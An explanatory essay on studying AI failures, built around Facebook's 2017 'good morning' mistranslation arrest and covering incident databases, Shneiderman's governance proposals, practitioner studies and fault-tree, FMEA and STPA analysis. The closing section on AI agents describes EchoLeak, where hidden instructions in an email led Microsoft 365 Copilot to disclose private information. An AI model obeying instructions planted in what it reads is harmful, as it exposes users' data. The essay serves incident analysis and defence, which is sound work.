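# Learning from Failures and Incident Analysis in Human-Centred AI Design

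## What learning from failure means in AI design

In AI design, learning from failure means studying cases where AI systems went wrong so that designers can prevent the same harm from happening again. Advocates borrowed the practice from aviation, where investigators examine accidents and record their findings in a shared database. One case they cite involves a greeting on Facebook.

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He captioned it with a colloquial Arabic phrase for "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer read the post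 before the arrest. Attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before, and the officers took the photograph and caption together as a threat. A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. They realised their mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours.

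Facebook apologised. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* quotes Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in the company's language technologies group, as saying that it had "taken steps to address this particular issue". He did not say what the steps were. Haaretz reported that the district police had confirmed the details, but according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release.

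### Terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has a part in causing harm, such as the arrest. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The mistranslation would have been a near miss if an Arabic speaker had read the post before officers set out. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, such as translating a harmless phrase as a threat.

A contributing factor is a condition that helped to produce a failure without being its only cause. The arrest had several, including the faulty translation, the bulldozer in the picture and the absence of anyone who could read the original. The AI system need not be the main factor. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The arrest probably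 would not have, even though a phone call to an Arabic-speaking colleague could also have prevented it.

A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of a failure, its causes and the changes that follow. Facebook's three-sentence statement gave no cause, so it was not a post-mortem.

Human-centred AI means designing AI around the people who use it or are affected by it, and keeping them in control. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman (2021) wrote in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* that the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". A year earlier, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) had argued that designers should usually seek high levels of both automation and human control, and rejected the common assumption that more automation must mean less human control.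 This affects what counts as a design failure. An engineer who looks only at the translation model would correct the phrase and consider the problem solved. A human-centred designer would also ask how the app presented the translation, and whether a reader with no Arabic could tell that it might be wrong.

Organisations that collect AI incidents disagree about whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes them. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which qualifies as an incident even though nobody is hurt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, would not count it. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm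 and classes near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The difference is partly one of labels, since the monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also collects hazards, but it still changes the counts. Of 100 entries labelled under an early scheme of the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Anyone applying the OECD's definition to that set would have to drop the 15 and investigate the 44. Laws differ in a similar way. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, while California's law on frontier models also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm.

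### Where the idea came from

The case for an AI incident database dates from 2020, when McGregor argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. His main model was aviation, and he attributed part of that industry's safety to its shared records. Aviation's terms do not exactly match those used for AI. As McGregor explains, an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. An aviation incident is therefore close to what the OECD calls a hazard.

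McGregor expected different people to use the database in different ways. A product manager planning a recommender system for children could read that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car could read about a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her picture on the side of a bus, and add such images to the car's safety tests. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the "good morning" arrest, number 72 in the database. McGregor also wanted the database to help employees persuade their colleagues to act. They could do this more easily with a link to a documented harm, and the company could no longer plead ignorance.

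Shneiderman reached a similar position through design. In his February 2020 paper, he called for audit trails, which he compared to flight data recorders, and for internal boards to review failures and near misses. In his 2021 essay, he explicitly predicted that learning from hundreds of incidents, such as a Tesla's collision with a white truck, would bring safer cars sooner, but he offered no measurements to support this.

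### The claim in four steps

The claim that studying failures makes AI safer has four steps:

1. Someone notices a failure.
2. Someone works out its cause.
3. The designers change the design.
4. Harm falls.

In the translation case the police took a few hours to notice the failure, and newspapers made it public a week later.

The cause is much less clear. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log proposed several explanations in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The software might have swapped one letter, turning the verb into "slaughter them". It might have picked a rare dictionary sense of the right verb, "to attack by morning". Or it might have confused the verb with a similar one that can mean "hurt". The post included an invitation for someone from Facebook's translation team to explain, but nobody from the company did so in the comments. The repair depends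 on the cause. If the software was swapping letters in words it did not recognise, engineers would need to change how it handles unfamiliar words. If it recognised the word but chose the wrong sense, they would more likely need better examples of colloquial Arabic.

Facebook said it had changed something, but "this particular issue" could mean one phrase or a whole class of errors. Another commenter on the blog described a narrow repair. The commenter recalled that Facebook had translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" for months, and later stopped translating the greeting at all. If this is accurate, the company removed a wrong output, perhaps without understanding the error, and users lost the translation. Such a repair can reduce harm even when nobody has completed the second step, but the underlying fault may remain and cause errors in other phrases.

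To show that harm has fallen, somebody has to count comparable errors and divide by exposure, which is how much people used the system. If harmful mistranslations double while the number of translated posts grows fourfold, the rate has halved. Facebook's statement contained no such figures, only the remark that its translations were "getting better each day", which may well have been true on average. The company had finished moving to a neural network system in August 2017, two months before the arrest, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*, which described the new system as more accurate than the old. But a better model can improve average accuracy without much effect on the frequency of dangerous errors.

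Recurrence means that a failure of the same kind happens again after people knew about it. Quartz mentions another Facebook mistranslation from around that time, in which an affectionate Spanish word came out as an ethnic slur. Atherton and McGregor treat a later event as a "variant" of an earlier one when it involves the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Nobody can apply this test to the two mistranslations without knowing why they happened, so leaving the second step unfinished also prevents reliable measurement of the fourth. Sidhu and colleagues list a related difficulty among the field's unsolved problems, namely whether to count a repeated failure as one incident or many.

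Evidence for one step in learning from failure is not evidence for the next. If designers read a set of incident records and then list more possible harms for a product they are planning, they have become better at noticing harms. They may still misjudge the causes, lack the authority to change the product, or make a change that does not make it safer.

McGregor's own example shows how wide the gap can be. His risk officer learns from the "good morning" case that no technical method could then rule out such errors, and that one good practice is to mark the text clearly as a machine translation. But a Language Log commenter noticed that the screenshot of the 2017 post already had a link inviting readers to rate the translation. The officers had at least a hint that they were not reading the man's own words, and they still arrested him. A clearer label might have helped more, but the case gives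 little reason to think that a label alone would have been enough. Only a test with readers who have to act on a translation could settle that question.

Official reporting schemes also leave a gap between recording an incident and changing the system involved. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, in the hope that organisations will learn from harms elsewhere and prevent similar ones, but they state that they give no specific guidelines on preventive or corrective action. That division of labour is reasonable, but a country could adopt the whole framework without changing any AI system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise treats learning after a report as a separate design question from who must report what.

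### Two doubts

McGregor assumes that companies repeat mistakes because they do not know about them. If so, a searchable record addresses the cause. But a team can know about a failure and still lack the time, money or incentive to prevent it, in which case more records will change little. Shneiderman acknowledges this objection in a Communications of the ACM viewpoint. He notes that some critics regard audit trails and extra testing as luxuries most software teams cannot afford, and that sceptics expect companies under competitive pressure to make only a "modest and fleeting" commitment to safety practices. He answers that companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and submit to independent oversight, though he allows that they may need years to make serious commitments. Neither side supports its position with data. The translation case fits the sceptics' account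 at least as well as McGregor's, because Facebook already knew that its translations could be wrong. Ayan's statement described occasional mistakes of this kind as something to expect.

The other doubt is that future failures may not resemble past ones. McGregor himself points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, while people can apply AI to almost anything, so an AI incident database has to accommodate contexts and failures that nobody foresaw. Sidhu and colleagues add that systems in use may fail in ways that earlier safety tests could not have covered, because of new behaviours, deliberate attacks or uses the developers never planned for. The categories used to sort incidents also become outdated. A scheme based on technology and drawn up before the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

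How much an old case helps with a new system depends a good deal on how people describe it. If they describe it narrowly, as translation software mistaking a colloquial Arabic greeting for a threat, engineers can test for that error directly, but the next dangerous error will probably involve different words. A broader description is that officials acted on a machine's output that nobody qualified had checked. That failure can happen again with systems that do no translation, but it gives engineers far less to fix.

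## Design frameworks that call for studying failures

Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, makes 15 recommendations, five each for software teams, the organisations that employ them, and the outside bodies that oversee an industry. All three groups can learn from a failure, but they see different evidence and have the power to change different things. Three of the recommendations deal directly with failures: audit trails, reporting of failures and near misses, and internal review boards.

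### Who does what

Software teams are responsible for audit trails, the logs that Shneiderman compares to flight data recorders. In his Communications of the ACM viewpoint, he writes that after a failure or a near miss, analysts would use the log to work out what happened, or how people avoided the danger, and then recommend changes to the design and to training. This depends on the log recording the relevant information. In the "good morning" case, a record of the translation software's intermediate steps might have revealed the cause of the error, but somebody would have had to interview the officers to learn why they believed the result.

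Shneiderman treats reporting as a management responsibility. His models for public reporting are NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event reporting system. For technical faults, he suggests Bugzilla, which software developers use to track bugs. His examples of near misses include small mistakes that someone easily fixed and dangerous practices that people could still avoid. He also asks leaders to deal openly with failures, presumably because employees who expect blame will keep quiet.

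Internal review boards then discuss the reports. Shneiderman models them on hospital review boards, where managers, staff and others meet monthly to discuss failures and near misses and to recognise people who handled a serious problem well. He notes that Google, Microsoft and Facebook have set up internal review processes for AI. But approving products before launch is a different job from studying what went wrong afterwards. Shneiderman's February 2020 paper listed boards that review failures separately from boards that oversee future plans and past practices. The October list has a single item, "internal review boards for problems and future plans", so a company could claim to follow it while reviewing only its plans.

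Outside oversight comes from people who do not depend on the company's goodwill. Accounting firms would audit AI projects. Insurers would compensate people for failures and could refuse to cover systems that do not meet their requirements, as they already do with buildings. Shneiderman also includes regulators, professional bodies and campaign groups. One campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, noticed gender and racial bias in large technology companies' facial recognition products, and he credits it with getting the companies to reduce that bias within two years.

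Others have since taken up parts of the scheme. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, treats government regulation as a fourth level, which makes sense because a government can compel a company to act, whereas an auditor can only advise it. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute argued at a July 2024 workshop for safety certification by an outside organisation.

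### Where a failure enters the design process

Shneiderman's list assigns responsibilities but doesn't say when in a design project people should consider past failures. The 2019 edition of ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes a process with four activities. Designers study the context in which people will use a product, specify what those users need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. If the evaluation exposes a problem, they return to whichever activity has to change. Designers therefore learn about failures through evaluation, which can continue after release as long-term monitoring.

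The important decision is how far back in the design process to go. Suppose Facebook's designers had treated the arrest as an evaluation result. If they concluded that the model handled colloquial Arabic badly, they would return to the design and improve the model. But they might instead conclude that they had pictured the reader as a friend scrolling through a feed, when the actual reader was a police officer looking for threats. They would then have to return to the context of use, which could lead to a different product, perhaps one that shows the original text beside the translation.

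Technology companies have published more specific advice. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, from 2019, has 18 guidelines, including a group on what should happen when the system is wrong. One is to make it easy for users to edit, refine or recover from a wrong result. Microsoft's HAX Playbook helps teams list the likely failures of a product that works with language and simulate them with little effort, so that they can watch how users react before engineers build anything. The chapter on errors and "graceful failure" in Google's *People + AI Guidebook* advises designers to give users a way forward when the AI fails, for instance by letting them take over the task by hand.

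This advice is mostly about the moment of failure. Correcting a bad translation fixes one output, but the company learns from it only if it collects the correction and someone looks at it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses more on what the organisation does next. Version 1.0, from January 2023, calls for organisations to tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and to follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from them.

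The NIST framework is voluntary, according to the University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI*, which describes four National Academies workshops that drew on the framework. Shneiderman chaired the workshops with Mona Sloane, a data scientist at the university. Many participants wanted companies to publish their impact assessments, and some called for accessible databases of harms and the contexts in which they happened. Sloane argued that organisations have their own reasons to adopt such guidelines even without federal regulation, because the guidelines help them anticipate real risks.

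### When affected people study the failures

In most of these frameworks, the people who build or manage a system also study its failures. In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) gave part of that work to people affected by the system. They studied an algorithm that a US county had used for more than three years to prioritise homeless applicants for housing. It predicts the likelihood of three outcomes if an applicant remains without housing for the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health inpatient stay funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. The county uses the resulting scores to place people on waiting lists.

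Two local service providers joined the project as co-authors and used their personal networks to collect 45 accounts of people the algorithm had harmed. The team sorted the accounts into seven types of failure. These include problematic proxies, where the system measures a poor substitute for what it is supposed to measure; training data that do not match the people the system assesses; and the lack of a workable way to contest a decision. For each type, the team invented a story and drew it as a four-panel comic, because many of the people they wanted to hear from had difficulty reading.

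They then showed the comics to 22 people in six workshops and two individual interviews. Eleven had experienced homelessness, eight were frontline workers or service providers, and three were policy advocates. After each comic, the researchers asked what could help someone in that situation.

In the comic about proxies, Charlie gets a low score because he avoids mental health services after encountering violence in institutions. One participant said he and many others stayed away from emergency rooms because of the cost. A worker said she knew many people like Charlie. Participants proposed that the county also count visits to street medical services, which already keep records and are trusted more than hospitals by homeless people. This failure would be easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test, since an algorithm can predict emergency room visits well and still rank need poorly.

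Participants also described how they already responded to the failures. Workers had learned to ask gradually about domestic violence, because some people who first answered "no" later recognised their experience as abuse. A small group had written its own assessment form for contesting scores. The county also held regular conferences where workers discussed applicants whose scores looked wrong. These conferences resemble Shneiderman's review boards, but they dealt with individual applicants rather than the algorithm's design. Some participants opposed repairing the algorithm at all and said the county should open more shelters and hospitals.

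Tang and colleagues conclude from what participants said during the sessions that the cards helped people understand the causes of failures. They did not test anyone's understanding before and after, or compare the workshops with discussions held without the cards. Much of the analysis was also done before the workshops. The seven types closely match an existing academic classification, and the researchers supplied cards with possible remedies to start the discussion, which may have influenced some of the proposals. The strongest result is probably the detail about street medicine, which came from people's own experience and which an engineer could act on.

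Nobody has shown that the county acted on it. The researchers worked independently of the county and acknowledge that they had little ability to intervene in decisions about the algorithm. Participants expected the data to be hard to obtain because agencies rarely share records. Hong Shen, one of the researchers, has continued the work with social service organisations through Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI*, which aims to let communities evaluate and shape such systems.

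### What practitioners say they do

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 about how companies handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning. All of them assessed, managed or researched these risks. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

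Participants usually began an assessment by brainstorming possible harms and reading about the known effects of related technologies, so they did learn about past failures. But many said they lacked the time to read as deeply as they wanted. Finding harms was harder after launch, and participants described no rigorous way to find social and ethical harms in a released product. Their companies therefore depended on reports from users, journalists or outside auditors for the first of the four steps.

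Noticing a risk did not mean that anybody would fix it. The ethicists and social scientists who found risks often worked outside the product team and had to persuade it to make changes. Product teams had incentives to launch, and one ethics analyst said her field's work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Some teams that assessed a component had no power to act on what they found. Some repairs would take months or years, and companies had no clear rules about which ones could wait. Participants from four of the six companies described formal ethics review, but coverage was patchy where teams could choose whether to take part.

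This evidence is relevant to the disagreement between McGregor, who blames repeated mistakes on a lack of shared records, and sceptics, who blame a lack of money or incentive. The participants complained of gaps in their knowledge, especially about new technologies with no history. But most of the obstacles they described would remain even if they all had a perfect incident database. Shneiderman's recommendation on leadership addresses those obstacles more directly than his recommendation on audit trails does.

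Rismani and colleagues also introduced participants to two methods from safety engineering, including failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways each part of a system can fail. Participants liked the methods' structure but doubted that their companies would adopt them. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The interviewer spent only about five minutes explaining each method, using an example unrelated to AI, and about ten discussing it, so these are first impressions. Most participants worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America, and confidentiality limited what some could say.

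For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) later interviewed 17 technical contributors from a wider range of organisations (universities, government, industry and nonprofits) about internal AI governance. They found that organisations defined such governance in different ways. This makes uptake hard to count, because two organisations may both report having a review board but mean different things by it. Interviews with 17 or 30 people can show how the work goes wrong in particular places, but not what share of companies study their failures.

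### What developers write down

Written documentation gives a broader but shallower picture. Developers who share an AI model often publish a model card with it, a short document describing the model's purpose and limits. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, as they stood in July 2024. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's request for risk details unanswered. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections.

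The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in a 2022 snapshot to 14%, and the sections had become shorter. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model reuse its original text.

They then compared the risks that developers mentioned with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of risk or harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
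|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, which is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Academic researchers came closer to the incident record than developers did, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks in a large repository of their work. When developers did mention a relevant risk, they often described it too vaguely to help. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces". A designer could not tell from this who might be harmed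 or how, and Rao and colleagues recommend that a risk description should at least state the situation in which the harm might occur.

The comparison cannot show whether developers read about incidents, because model cards describe models, while incidents involve finished products in use. Most of the models on Hugging Face work with language, whereas the incident database also covers other systems, such as warehouse robots. A developer who publishes a small model for sorting customer reviews may leave fraud out of the model card because the model is of no use to a fraudster. The database also relies on news reports, and journalists may find a deepfake scam more interesting than a biased classifier.

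The labels add some uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract and sort the risks, and its labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. In a test on risks that other researchers had sorted by hand, many of the mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation or system failures. The gap for malicious use is too wide for such errors to explain easily. The low figures for overreliance are less certain, because an incident can have several contributing factors. Classifying the "good morning" arrest as misinformation, for example, would leave out the officers' overreliance, which matters most to a human-centred designer.

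Rao and colleagues advise developers to use lists of known risks as checklists. Some of the same researchers built *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that retrieves similar incidents and model cards for developers writing risk reports.

### How much rests on other industries

Shneiderman borrows from aviation and medicine because he believes the practices worked there. He writes that flight data recorders have been "so effective in civil aviation" and that monthly hospital reviews can make patients much safer, but he gives no figures for either claim in these passages. In a piece for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he also argues that analysing failures will clarify what humans are responsible for as automation increases. This would be a reason to study failures even if the accident rate stayed the same, since people harmed by a system need to know who should answer for it.

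Shneiderman also argues from disasters, blaming designers who put autonomy first for stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. He gives most detail on the Boeing case, where the automatic control system depended on a single sensor. In his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Each of these failings suggests a specific change, as incident analysis should. But he chose the cases to illustrate a view he already held, and disasters involving too much automation cannot show how often too little causes harm. He accepts that too little automation can also be harmful, and gives the example of systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast.

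Rismani and colleagues report that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but that its successful adoption in medical devices and cars came with changes in regulation and in how companies worked. If so, nobody can credit the improvement to the methods of analysis alone, and a software company that copies the methods without these changes may get much less benefit. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily handle machine learning.

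Recording failures can also change behaviour in ways that look like learning. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the National Academies workshops about students who used an AI-based system to practise surgery. According to the University of Virginia, they avoided mistakes because they were afraid the system would record them, not because they had learned more. Anyone who looked only at the error count would have thought the training was working. Similarly, if a company's near-miss reports fall by half, its systems may have become safer, or its employees may have become more careful about what they admit.

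A comparison group would help separate these explanations. A large company could introduce monthly failure reviews in some product teams and not in others, then have outsiders count the harmful failures in each group's products relative to how much those products are used. None of the studies by Rismani, Tang or Rao and their colleagues made such a comparison, and none set out to. Shneiderman presents his 15 recommendations as a way to start discussions that could lead to validated practices. Rismani and colleagues ask other researchers to test whether the safety engineering methods work for machine learning.

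Much of what such a test requires is still missing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (July 2026) lists standard classifications, reporting pipelines and shared incident repositories among the things AI safety research has yet to develop. It also calls for measuring when users stop checking an AI system's output. Without such measurements, a company could follow every recommendation about reporting and still have no record of the overreliance that led to an arrest in the translation case.

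## How an AI failure is analysed

A review board needs a method for working out what happened in a failure. Safety engineers have several, and the choice affects which repair they recommend. The "good morning" arrest is simple enough to analyse by hand with three of these methods. Most of the evidence about it comes from press reports, so some questions will stay open whichever method an analyst uses.

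### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the event that engineers want to prevent. They ask what had to happen for it to occur, then ask the same about each answer until they reach causes they can act on. They join causes with AND if all of them were necessary, and with OR if any one would have been enough. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives the example of a metal tank that bursts. Moisture corrodes the metal, and the weakened metal gives way at a certain operating pressure. The rupture requires weak metal AND that pressure, so engineers can prevent it by strengthening the metal or keeping the pressure down.

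For the arrest, an analyst would write "officers arrest a man over a harmless post" at the top, with four conditions joined by AND beneath it:

- The post came to the officers' attention.
- Facebook's software translated the greeting as a call for violence.
- The bulldozer in the photograph seemed to confirm that reading.
- No Arabic speaker read the post before the arrest.

The rival technical explanations go under the mistranslation, joined by OR. They include the swapped letter, the confused verbs, and a Language Log commenter's suggestion that the software had translated the Arabic into English and then the English into Hebrew, losing the context.

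It is also unclear how the post reached the police, since Arab News mentions a notification but not who sent it. Gizmodo reports that the Israeli military monitors Palestinians' social media for signs of attacks, and another Language Log commenter suspected that the police were using automated monitoring that worked from translations. If that guess is right, the mistranslation belongs in the tree twice, because it first drew attention to the post and then led the officers to see the post as a threat. Two conditions that look separate would then share a cause, making the arrest much less of a coincidence than it seems.

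The four conditions are joined by AND, so removing any one of them should prevent the arrest. The obvious one to remove is the lack of a reader, by requiring an Arabic speaker to read a post before anyone makes an arrest. This rule would work whatever had confused the software, so the police could adopt it before Facebook finds the fault.

The tree is less certain than it looks. Each AND is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the officers might have arrested the man for the words "hurt them" even without the bulldozer. Engineers often attach a probability to each condition and multiply, which works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose an Arabic speaker checks nine out of ten alarming posts. Wrongful arrests will fall by 90% if the unchecked posts are much like the others, but by far less if officers skip the check whenever a post looks urgent. Leveson and Thomas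 object more broadly that these calculations treat failures as chance events, although people and software do not fail by chance the way metal parts do.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction, from the ways each part could fail to the consequences. Engineers commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm. They then multiply the three ratings to decide what to repair first. A translation team might have filled in a worksheet like this one, in which all the ratings are invented:

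| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase becomes a threat | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The same failure, with the original text shown | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Real threat becomes a harmless phrase | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Holiday greeting becomes a greeting for another religion's holiday | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |

The worksheet includes a failure that the fault tree leaves out, in which the software translates a real threat as harmless. An analyst working back from a wrongful arrest has no reason to consider this failure, but a team listing everything the software could get wrong probably would. The worksheet also lets the team compare repairs. For example, showing the original text beside the translation appears to cut the score for a false threat from 216 to 81.

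That improvement depends on whether the reader knows Arabic. Commenters on Language Log could make out both the Arabic word and the Hebrew translation in an image of the post, so the original may well have been on the officers' screen already. An Arabic speaker would have spotted the error at once. For officers who knew no Arabic, the error was as hard to detect as before, and the rating should have stayed at 8. The worksheet has only one box for detection, so it cannot record separate ratings for different kinds of reader.

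Occurrence is also hard to rate. Facebook said it was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz. At that volume, an error that affects one post in a billion would happen more than 1,600 times a year, though its rate seems low enough for the lowest rating. Estimates of rare failures can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

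Multiplying the ratings is misleading because they are ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. The missed threat scores 9 × 2 × 6 = 108 and the wrong holiday greeting scores 3 × 6 × 6 = 108, although the first could kill people and the second would mostly annoy them. If the team revised its severity scale and moved the greeting from 3 to 4, still far below the missed threat's 9, the greeting would score 144 and move ahead of the missed threat in the queue. A sensible team would look at severity separately and require action on any failure rated 9 or 10, however low the product of its three ratings.

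### System-theoretic analysis

Leveson and Thomas argue that both kinds of analysis overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on the legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as the engineers expected. Nobody had put this noise in the software's requirements, so the software, working as designed, shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

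One approach treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, acts on something and receives feedback about it. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Introduction* that the controller relies on a picture of the situation built from that feedback, and may do something dangerous if the picture is wrong. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before an accident and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) after one.

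STPA has four steps. Engineers decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the controllers and the feedback between them, look for unsafe actions, and work out what could lead to each. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller fails to take it, takes it when doing so is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

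Analysing why a failure happened can change how it is repaired. The brake pedals in an Austrian flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots kept pressing harder and for longer. The operators could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but Leveson and Thomas conclude that the best repair was to add the missing feedback to the software.

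In the translation case, the unsafe action was the arrest. The officers acted on a false belief, and nothing corrected it until they questioned the man. A CAST analyst would ask why it could not have been corrected earlier. The link for rating the translation did not help, because only someone who knows both languages can rate a translation properly. The analyst might recommend that the software warn readers when it finds several possible meanings and one of them is violent. The police would still need a rule for responding to the warning.

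The same questions apply to Facebook's engineers, who control the software and need to know when it makes mistakes. A man who writes in Arabic has little reason to look at the Hebrew translation of his own post, and most people who read the Hebrew can't check it against the Arabic. Whoever sees the error is therefore unlikely to recognise it, and the engineers get no feedback about it. One possible repair is to let authors preview and correct translations of their posts. Neither the fault tree nor the FMEA worksheet leads naturally to that idea, because the feedback was missing from the start and no part of the system failed at that point.

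Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes plus many more, at lower cost. They teach the method, and for some of these comparisons they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Finding more possible causes also does not mean fewer accidents. Their more persuasive claim is that in some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know had happened. The analysts therefore could not work backwards from the answer, though the introduction to Leveson and Thomas's handbook doesn't give the number of cases. STPA doesn't score the unsafe actions it identifies, so a team that lists 50 still has to decide which to address first.

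### Analysing AI agents

Facebook's software only produced a translation, whereas an AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, using software tools such as a browser or an email account. An investigator therefore has to consider many more points at which something could have gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

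System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and its user). Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a tool that stops working, are specific to a particular use. For example, a customer support agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup.

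Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. Ezell and colleagues sort them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrate them with a coding agent that is adding payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate. It might misunderstand what a subscription is and charge customers only once. It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available, or write the correct code but leave out error handling. The labels describe behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues say that they do not assume a human-like mind.

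The framework's most practical part links each group of causes to the records that an investigator needs to check for it.

| Possible cause | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of changes to the system |
| Contextual factors | The user's requests, web pages and other outside information, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
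| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions can also help identify system and contextual factors, as can basic details such as the time of each event.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and Copilot would then disclose private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. The system factor was scaffolding that neither caught the incoming instructions nor stopped the private information from leaving. The contextual factor was an inbox that accepts messages from strangers.

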